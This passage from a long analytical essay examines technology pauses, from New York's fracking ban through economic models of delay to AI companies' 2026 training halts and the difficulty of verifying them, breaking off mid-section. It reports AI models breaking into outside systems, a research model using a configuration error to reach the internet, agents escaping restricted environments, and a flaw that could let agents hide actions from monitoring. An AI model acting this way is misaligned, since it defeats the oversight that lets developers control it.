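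On 17 December 2014, six weeks after Governor Andrew Cuomo won re-election, the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, advised against fracking because its effects on health were too uncertain. The environmental department formally prohibited it in June 2015, almost seven years after the pause began as a condition for issuing permits. The legislature put the ban into law in 2020.

The test for allowing drilling changed during the pause. In 2008 officials asked which precautions would make drilling acceptable, but in 2014 Zucker asked whether anyone had shown it to be safe. The second test is much harder to pass, because new studies can nearly always raise new doubts. Neither the original instruction nor the later ones specified what finding would allow drilling to begin.

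Supporters of the ban can reply that waiting produced evidence. Companies drilled thousands of wells across the border in Pennsylvania during those years, and researchers published many studies of the effects on water, air and health. New York could learn from these without taking the same risks. But the state's residents continued to burn gas, some of it from those wells, while landowners in its poorer rural counties lost the payments they had expected. Because the state's study had no deadline, two governors also avoided defending a ban before they were ready.

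### How far the research pauses apply to technology in wide use

Most of the researchers affected by the 2014 halt relied on the same funder. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories noticed that halt or the one in 1974, whereas a government that restricts cars or electricity faces complaints within days.

This affects when pauses end. Restrictions on research and new construction tend to overrun:

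| Pause | Planned length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu research, 2012 | 60 days | Lasted a year |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | 12 months | Lasted 38 months |
| Dutch hyperscale data centres, 2022 | 9 months | Permanent rule after almost 2 years |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | About 4 months | Still in force after 14 months |

By contrast, the Dutch government lifted its ban on Sunday driving after ten weeks, and West Germany dropped its motorway speed limit before the planned six months were over. These are only a handful of well-known cases, but the pattern makes sense, because far more people press to end a restriction on something they use than to end a research pause. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium did end with a new law ready, mainly because the parties had already argued over the phase-out for a decade.

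How a pause ends should depend on who bears the burden of waiting. A pause on research mainly needs a deadline that binds the officials doing the review. For a technology in daily use, the new rules have to be nearly finished before the pause starts, or users will force it to end while the rules are still in draft.

Restrictions on other technologies can also be lifted in stages, as they were after Asilomar. Japan did something similar when it approved reactors one at a time, but its inspectors had only 54 reactors to visit. Funders can likewise separate dangerous experiments from harmless ones, because researchers have to describe their experiments when they apply for grants. People who use a widely available technology rarely have to tell anyone what they intend to do with it, so officials would need a way to tell its uses apart before they could lift restrictions on some of them ahead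 of others.

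## When waiting is worth its cost

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a planner should delay developing a natural area. A planner who waits a year can still build, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. Waiting therefore has extra value if the planner expects to learn more about what the area is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that this value of keeping a choice open, a form of option value, exists even for a planner who is indifferent to risk.

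Waiting has option value only if two conditions hold. First, going ahead has to be hard to reverse, because otherwise people could try the technology and withdraw it if it caused harm. Lock-in can make reversal hard, as in the invented example, where technology D kept its users once enough people had adopted it. Second, somebody has to learn something during the delay. If nobody does, the planner faces the same choice later and has lost the benefits in the meantime.

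Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* applies similar reasoning to AI. It argues that anyone who thinks AI could transform society should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. Governments can do this without halting anything, for example by hiring experts and collecting information.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can allow a new technology now or pause it first. In this invented example, allowing it now yields 100 with probability 0.7 and −150 with probability 0.3, an average of 70 − 45 = 25. A pause reduces whatever value comes later by a tenth.

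- If the pause reveals the truth, the government allows the technology only if it is beneficial. The pause is then worth 0.9 × 70 = 63.
- If the pause teaches nothing, the government takes the same gamble later, which is worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5.

If q is the chance that the pause reveals the truth, pausing is worth 22.5 + 40.5q, which is more than 25 when q is above about 6 per cent.

With such a low threshold, pausing almost always looks right, but the threshold depends heavily on the input numbers. Each row after the first changes one of them.

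| Change | Allow now | Pause reveals the truth | Pause teaches nothing | Chance of learning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 63 | 22.5 | 6% |
| Harm has a probability of 0.1 | 75 | 81 | 67.5 | 56% |
| Pause costs half of later value | 25 | 35 | 12.5 | 56% |
| Harm costs 20 instead of 150 | 64 | 63 | 57.6 | Pausing never wins |

The last row shows why irreversibility matters. If the government can notice the harm early and withdraw the technology at a loss of only 20, it does better by going ahead than by pausing, even if the pause is certain to reveal the truth.

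Suppose rivals deploy the technology anyway and cause a share L of the harm. With the original numbers and certain learning, the pause is worth 63 − 45L, which is less than the value of going ahead once L is above about 84 per cent. If the probability of harm is only 0.1, that threshold falls to 40 per cent. A pause can therefore be worthwhile despite such leakage, but leakage matters more when the risk is small.

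The example makes several simplifying assumptions. It has only two outcomes, and the pause reveals either everything or nothing, whereas real tests sometimes give the wrong answer. It assumes that rivals cause harm immediately, that they add no harm if the government also goes ahead, and that nobody benefits from what they sell. It also assumes that the government acts on what it learns, but Swiss politicians kept renewing their halt on genetically modified crops after researchers had found no harm.

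### Adopting a technology one sector at a time

The example treats deployment as a single decision, but a government could let hospitals use a technology while keeping it out of schools. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model this kind of gradual adoption. The two MIT economists imagine a planner who can move each sector of the economy from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. They make these assumptions:

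- The new technology could replace the old one in every sector, and it improves faster.
- It may turn out to have disastrous uses. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely the planner thinks a disaster is.
- A disaster harms every sector that uses the technology, and the harm is proportional to the technology's capability.
- Some sectors cannot switch back afterwards. The planner switches back all the others, because the harm now exceeds the benefit.

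Under these assumptions, the planner should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm. A sector should switch once its extra output each year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck.

Under this rule, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sector's old technology produces 1 unit a year and the new one produces 1.5, so switching gains 0.5 a year. Suppose also that each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck with the new technology.

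A sector that gets stuck gives up the old technology's output, which is worth 25 today if it grows by 1 per cent a year and the planner discounts the future at 5 per cent. The sector also suffers a net harm that starts at 0.6 a year and grows with the technology.

- If the new technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the net harm is worth 20 today. The expected loss is 1 per cent of 45, or 0.45 a year. This is less than the gain of 0.5, so the sector should switch.
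- If it improves by 3 per cent a year, the net harm is worth 30. The expected loss is then 0.55 a year, so the sector should wait.

The wait can be short. Suppose the 1 per cent is the product of a one-in-five chance that a disaster is coming, a 10 per cent chance each year that it strikes if it is coming, and an even chance of getting stuck. After about nine months without a disaster, the planner is optimistic enough to switch. In a sector where the harm would be twice the technology's output, the wait would be between five and six years.

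Acemoglu and Lensman give a second reason for going slowly. When a technology improves quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it. But faster improvement also widens the new technology's advantage over the old one, which can at first justify earlier adoption. The argument for delay also depends on a disaster doing great harm.

In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it damaged democracy. The economists would prefer a separate tax for each sector. If that is impractical, they suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely. That would be narrower than a general pause and closer to how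 the scientists at Asilomar sorted experiments by risk.

The assumption that favours waiting most is that people learn about the dangers equally fast however widely they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by saying that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is plausible for cyber attacks, which specialists can test in a laboratory, but less so for the effect of chatbots on how children learn, which may take years of use in real schools to appear.

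When people have to use a technology to learn about it, a limited trial will teach them more than a halt. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted experiment, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that in many of the cases he models, making companies liable for harm works better than restricting them beforehand. But liability deters companies only up to the amount they can pay, so it is weakest against very large or irreversible harms.

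### Who loses from delay

Arrow and Fisher's planner could build later, but for someone who dies waiting for a cure, delay is as irreversible as any disaster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on this point. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

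About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise their life expectancy as long as its chance of killing everyone was below 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is about 40.

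That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that success would give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them only 60 years, compared with 40 otherwise, the acceptable risk would fall to about 33 per cent.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in his basic model is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance of catastrophe if people launch now, and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. The formula gives these delays in years:

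| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| 25% | 0 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The longest delays are justified when research progresses at a moderate pace. If it achieves almost nothing, people die waiting for little benefit, and if it moves very fast, a short delay provides most of the safety gains.

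Bostrom favours moving quickly to AI with roughly human-level general ability, then pausing before full deployment, usually for a few months or years. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AI reaches that level, because researchers could then study the actual system instead of weaker ones. He also warns that people who think an early pause was pointless may refuse a later one that would have helped more.

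Bostrom's estimates of benefit are much less certain than the harm economists measured after the nuclear shutdowns using records of power stations, prices and deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, so a year's delay would cause about 62 million deaths only if superintelligence could prevent nearly all deaths immediately. New treatments normally need trials, factories and clinics before they reach patients. Bostrom himself makes this point about AI just short of general ability.

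He also counts only the interests of people alive now, and leaves future generations for later work. He acknowledges that including them can make even a very long delay worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction. Among people alive now, the old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable.

Some people reject his conclusion out of concern for their own lives. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, calls arguments for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and says he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts, such as how dangerous the first such systems would be and how much a delay would reduce the danger.

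An earlier timing model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), also suggested that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder worried that people who cared only about their own survival would accept a higher risk. A company's leaders are therefore poor judges of when everyone else should stop waiting. Similarly, firms in Acemoglu and Lensman's model ignore part of the harm they cause.

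### A pause that has to fit within a lead

How long to wait depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two promises:

- **A ceiling on risk.** The chance of a catastrophe in any month must stay below a set level.
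- **A deadline.** No stage of development may arrive later than it would have at full speed by more than the company's lead, or a rival could overtake.

In the model, an AI company divides its processing power, or compute, among serving customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later model less dangerous.

Gan takes most of the scenario's numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The company starts with AI that can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, it would take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control along the way. The closest rival would need about a year to catch up.

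Without safety research, the final model's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Even if the company devoted all its compute to safety, halving the hazard would take 2.9 months. Reaching the ceiling would take about 5.8 halvings, or 17 months. Development may last at most 30 months, the 18 it takes at full speed plus the 12-month lead. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not keep both promises under any policy.

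A pause satisfies both promises if it passes these tests:

- It begins before the monthly risk has ever exceeded the ceiling, because later research cannot undo a danger people have already run.
- The model already in use stays below the ceiling during the pause.
- The pause lasts long enough for safety research to keep later models below the ceiling once development resumes.
- It is no longer than the company's lead.

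Gan tests a pause that moves the compute for developing stronger models into safety research. The pause would need to last 17.2 months, but the lead allows only 12. In a harder variant, safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, but half of what researchers learn from the early models stops applying to the final ones. Even a pause that began immediately would then need to last 35.5 months.

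A pause that fails these tests can still be useful. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent, but the risk still exceeds the ceiling in some months. This can happen because the overall chance adds up the danger over the whole period, while the ceiling applies to each month separately.

The company can keep both promises by putting more compute into safety. It first devotes all its compute to safety research for a year, then develops stronger models at the original pace. Its compute quadruples during that year, so development then needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety. This policy works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent.

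Under this policy, customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise get over five years. If the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, it can use a gentler version, under which customers lose only 4.1 per cent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the regulator keep both promises with a smaller loss to customers, but the gentler version is also more dangerous. If safety research is exactly as productive as Gan assumes, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent under the gentler version and 2 per cent under the stricter one.

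If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down does more harm than the wasted pause in the worked example, which lost only a tenth of the value. The company spends longer using dangerous models that nobody has made safer. In the scenario, a rule that cuts development to 7.7 per cent of compute then raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not forecasts. Gan notes that the median estimate of the danger in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 per cent, far below 75. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rules and that outsiders can measure a monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody can yet do reliably.

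### The overhang objection

Progress may build up during a pause and arrive all at once when it ends. Companies could keep buying chips while barred from training stronger models, and researchers could keep finding better methods. Bostrom includes this "overhang" in a list of 14 ways a pause could backfire. He fears that AI would then advance explosively, without giving people a chance to adapt to weaker systems first. Something similar happened with American cars after the Second World War, when people who had saved money during the wartime restrictions were soon driving more than before.

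The same concern comes up in the debate over digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, who leaned slightly in favour of a moratorium on creating such systems until 2040. One argument against the moratorium was that it might delay their creation until more was at stake.

An overhang grows with the length of the pause. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a company has 1.4 times as much after three months, four times as much after a year and 64 times as much after three years. The objection is therefore much stronger against long pauses than short ones. Catching up also cancels part of the delay. A company that pauses for 12 months at the start and then returns to its usual division of compute finishes only 5.2 months late.

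Catching up could even reduce the danger, because the company would spend less time with each dangerous model. Gan calculates that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learned nothing. A pause that began after about month 13 would raise the chance, because the model in use by then would already be dangerous.

This result assumes that a given advance is no riskier when a company makes it faster. That is doubtful, since a hurried company has less time to test each model before it trains the next. Gan acknowledges that catching up could add to the risk if the assumption is wrong.

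A better answer to the objection is to limit the pace of development after the pause as well. If a regulator held development to an eighth of compute after a year's pause, as in the policy that keeps both promises, the company could use the stored-up compute for safety research or customers. If the rule expired with no further limit, the company could use it all to catch up.

A government could also restrict new chips and data centres during the pause, so that less compute built up. That would harm hospitals, universities and other users who had nothing to do with the danger. Researchers could still develop better methods on the machines they already had, so some overhang would remain.

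## Pauses in AI development since 2023

Gan's imagined company stops developing stronger models for a year. Real AI companies that have halted some of their work have usually done so for days or weeks, and they chose for themselves what to stop and when to start again.

### The six-month letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to human survival, published an open letter. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. If the companies did not agree quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

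The proposal specified what to restrict, the minimum length of the pause, and what to do during it. More than 50,000 people signed it within two months, but no laboratory paused and no government intervened.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of the early signatories it covered had signed the letter with much hope of a six-month pause. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Those who took part had signed mainly to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and all of them thought AI was developing too fast. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he disagreed with nearly every line of the letter. The two MIT students wrote the paper for a course, without peer review. Their sample is small, but it includes only people who backed the letter, so it probably overstates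 how many experts believed in the pause.

The interviewees blamed competition. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought a pause was unlikely partly because the companies did not trust each other to stop. A company that stopped alone could fall behind.

The letter's terms made this worse, because OpenAI would have had to stop at once, while a rival could have trained a model as good as GPT-4 and still complied. There was also no agreed way to measure whether a system was "more powerful" than GPT-4. Most of the people who signed in 2023 were asking others to stop, whereas the biologists who called for a halt in 1974 offered to postpone their own experiments. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

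The letter may have had some effect anyway. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who signed it, told the students that it gave cautious companies some cover. He believed they had slowed down, though he admitted that nobody could know.

### OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

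On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and the company rewards it for succeeding. The pause covered the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. The company also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August, and said it would rewrite its safety rules.

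A wider pause followed in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted research environments. Some succeeded by finding previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

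OpenAI used this 11-day pause to repair a fault so that the same work could continue, and it says its staff finished the repair. The pause therefore most resembles the grounding of an aircraft type. Nobody used it to ask how fast the company should develop stronger models or what it should use them for.

Outsiders could check very little of this. When OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, the training had already been running again for twice as long as it had been stopped. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations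 it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

### Anthropic's summer pause and the September essay

For several weeks in the summer, Anthropic also stopped training models in its riskier environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later attributed Anthropic's own incidents partly to poor filtering of broken environments, so the halt seems to have dealt with one of the causes.

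In July, employees in the industry had published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Employees cannot usually halt a training run, but chief executives can. On 12 September Amodei published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly. AI systems were beginning to speed up the development of their successors, he wrote, and researchers still understood only a tiny fraction of what happened inside them. He proposed three steps:

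- AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree common standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, possibly over a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Under the terms described in Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), evaluators would get desks, passes and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but could not delete findings for being unfavourable. Infobae calls this a serious measure but objects that letting people watch is different from slowing down.

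In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock market listing, while others, at the opposite end of the range, saw a proposal that went nowhere near far enough. Ten days after publishing the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. A company can release a finished model while slowing development of the next, but in September outsiders had no sign that Anthropic was doing so.

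### Anthropic's delay to its next model

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a general halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he wanted the industry to slow down. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely.

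His company had nevertheless paused something. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if its progress on safety and security does not satisfy it by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, lists what the company has been doing with the time:

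- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on safety and security, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.
- It has set up restricted computing clusters, so that hackers will find it harder to steal the weights, the numbers that determine how a model operates.
- It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.
- It is assessing whether major new training methods are safe, and whether people can monitor the resulting models, before it adopts them.

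The halt involved more preparation than most of the emergency restrictions on driving, but it is narrow. Anthropic could keep refining and selling its existing models, and it released new versions of two of them on 9 November. It has also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

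Amodei called six weeks substantial. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports him saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. The loss could be smaller if Anthropic partly catches up afterwards, as the company in Gan's scenario does. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has cited Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of compute as a reason to doubt its restraint. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied by listing decisions that had set the company back, such as delaying its Mythos model.

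### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic also announced that after training any later model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security work during the wait, once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait. He wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models significantly more capable than earlier ones.

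A 14-day wait will usually delay the next model by much less than 14 days, because researchers can go on using the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. A wait of w days then costs

w × (1 − 1/s)

days of progress. The formula gives these delays for two invented values of s:

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
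|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The rule therefore slows AI development only a little while each new model is slightly more useful to researchers than the last, and slows it more if AI becomes much better at building its successors, which fits the rule's purpose. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

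METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. About 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate compares one year with the next rather than one model with the next, so a single new model would normally add a smaller speed-up. On that evidence, a 14-day wait would probably set Anthropic back a few days per model.

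### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

Also on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly well-behaved system might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

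The proposal grew out of an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Announcing the proposal on X, Altman wrote that this was "not a natural position" for him, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

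exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n]

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as choosing at random among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

The measure would at least give companies a number to discuss, which the 2023 letter did not provide. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures, and Amodei welcomed this as a step towards a common measure. But Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore keep its perplexity above the minimum and still make its model much more capable by other means. OpenAI recommends using other evaluations as well, and these would have to detect such gains.

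Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two proposals of 30 November, neither of which would halt AI development now. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or use of a model. Altman and Brockman rely on standards that companies would agree on among themselves. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

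### Checking the dates and the exit conditions

The companies imposed each of the pauses below on themselves and set their own terms for ending them.

| Pause | What stopped | Length | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning, including its largest planned run | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | The company's account |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier training environments | Several weeks | The company's account |
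| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Reviewers had not verified the fixes to weaknesses they found earlier |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A prospectus mentions a delay |
| Anthropic, future models | Use of a new model to improve later ones | 14 days each | None announced |

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the November pause had happened, since outsiders did not see the original schedule and will not see when pretraining starts. The post cites the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, in which the company said it had recently decided to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The blogger accepts that Anthropic did postpone something,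 because companies risk legal action if they mislead investors.

The prospectus is decent evidence of a delay, but not of what staff did during it. It listed the delay among the risks to investors five weeks before Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure. Tech Trenches finds the timing suspicious because Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is poor evidence of how investors saw the delay.

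The 14-day rule is harder to check because safety research and capability research overlap, and Anthropic decides which is which. Its evaluators could look at records of which research jobs used the new model and report whether the company had kept the rule, but Anthropic has not announced such a check. The evaluators' access is also limited. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the laboratories have not delivered the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

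A company that judges whether its own exit condition has been met can also change that condition. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The blogger finds Kaplan's reasoning sound, and the interviewees described the same reasoning in 2023. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company drops it under competitive pressure.

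Amodei answers that companies should not be the judges. He writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and wants regulators who can block a model. That is a good reply for future rules, but it does not help anyone check the present delay. Mowshowitz raises a larger version of the problem. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely, but he does not explain how it would find that out. He also does not say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it.

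### Whether the proposed rules would favour large companies

In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was using fear to get rules that favored it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. He may well be right, but they could be sincere and still propose rules that help their own company.

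Tech Trenches makes the better argument. A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government testing and embedded evaluators. A smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier would face the same requirements with much less money. Amodei's proposed law would exempt companies well behind the frontier, which reduces the problem for most start-ups but not for the few that might overtake Anthropic.

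The waiting period, by contrast, would probably burden the leading company more than its followers. It applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, so the leader would wait most often, while a follower that was only catching up might not have to wait at all. Established companies therefore have more to gain from the testing rules than from the waiting period, and it would be worth watching which of the two they lobby for.

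### What has become binding on others

None of these pauses has produced a rule that binds another company, though they have had smaller effects outside the companies that paused. While testing its defences in September, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and a voluntary White House accord that month encouraged similar steps.

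According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's voluntary 2023 safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own, and California and New York later put the idea of such policies into law. This is good evidence for Amodei's hope that one company's example can spread. But the states did not adopt the part of the policy that mattered most for a pause, the promise to stop, and Anthropic itself later abandoned that promise.

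In October 2026 the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. It would have let only the Commerce Department seek a court order against a model. The department would have had to point to an imminent danger of deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to Tech Trenches. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things the company wanted. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he wrote that ideas such as those in Amodei's September essay were so new that staff were still working out whether and how to turn them into policy language. When Amodei set out the 60-to-90-day wait six weeks later, he did not name a bill that contained it or a member of Congress who would sponsor one.

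## Holding rivals to a pause

Until Congress passes something like Amodei's waiting period, an AI company that pauses cannot be sure that its rivals will pause too. It loses ground by stopping, while everyone shares whatever safety it gains. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race, and value the results as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
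| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B pauses, company A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause does not solve it, because each company would gain by breaking the promise. A fine of 2 for racing would solve it, because each company would then do better by pausing whatever the other did.

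Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the American laboratories' situation in the summer of 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma. By then, more than 1,200 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, acknowledging that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone and asking Washington to back an international framework.

The dilemma depends on the numbers, though. If racing alone were so dangerous that it was worth only 2, each company would prefer to pause as long as it expected the other to pause. Reassuring the companies about each other would then matter more than punishing them for racing.

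### When a moratorium suits each country

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply this reasoning to two countries that could build superintelligence. Their model has five variables:

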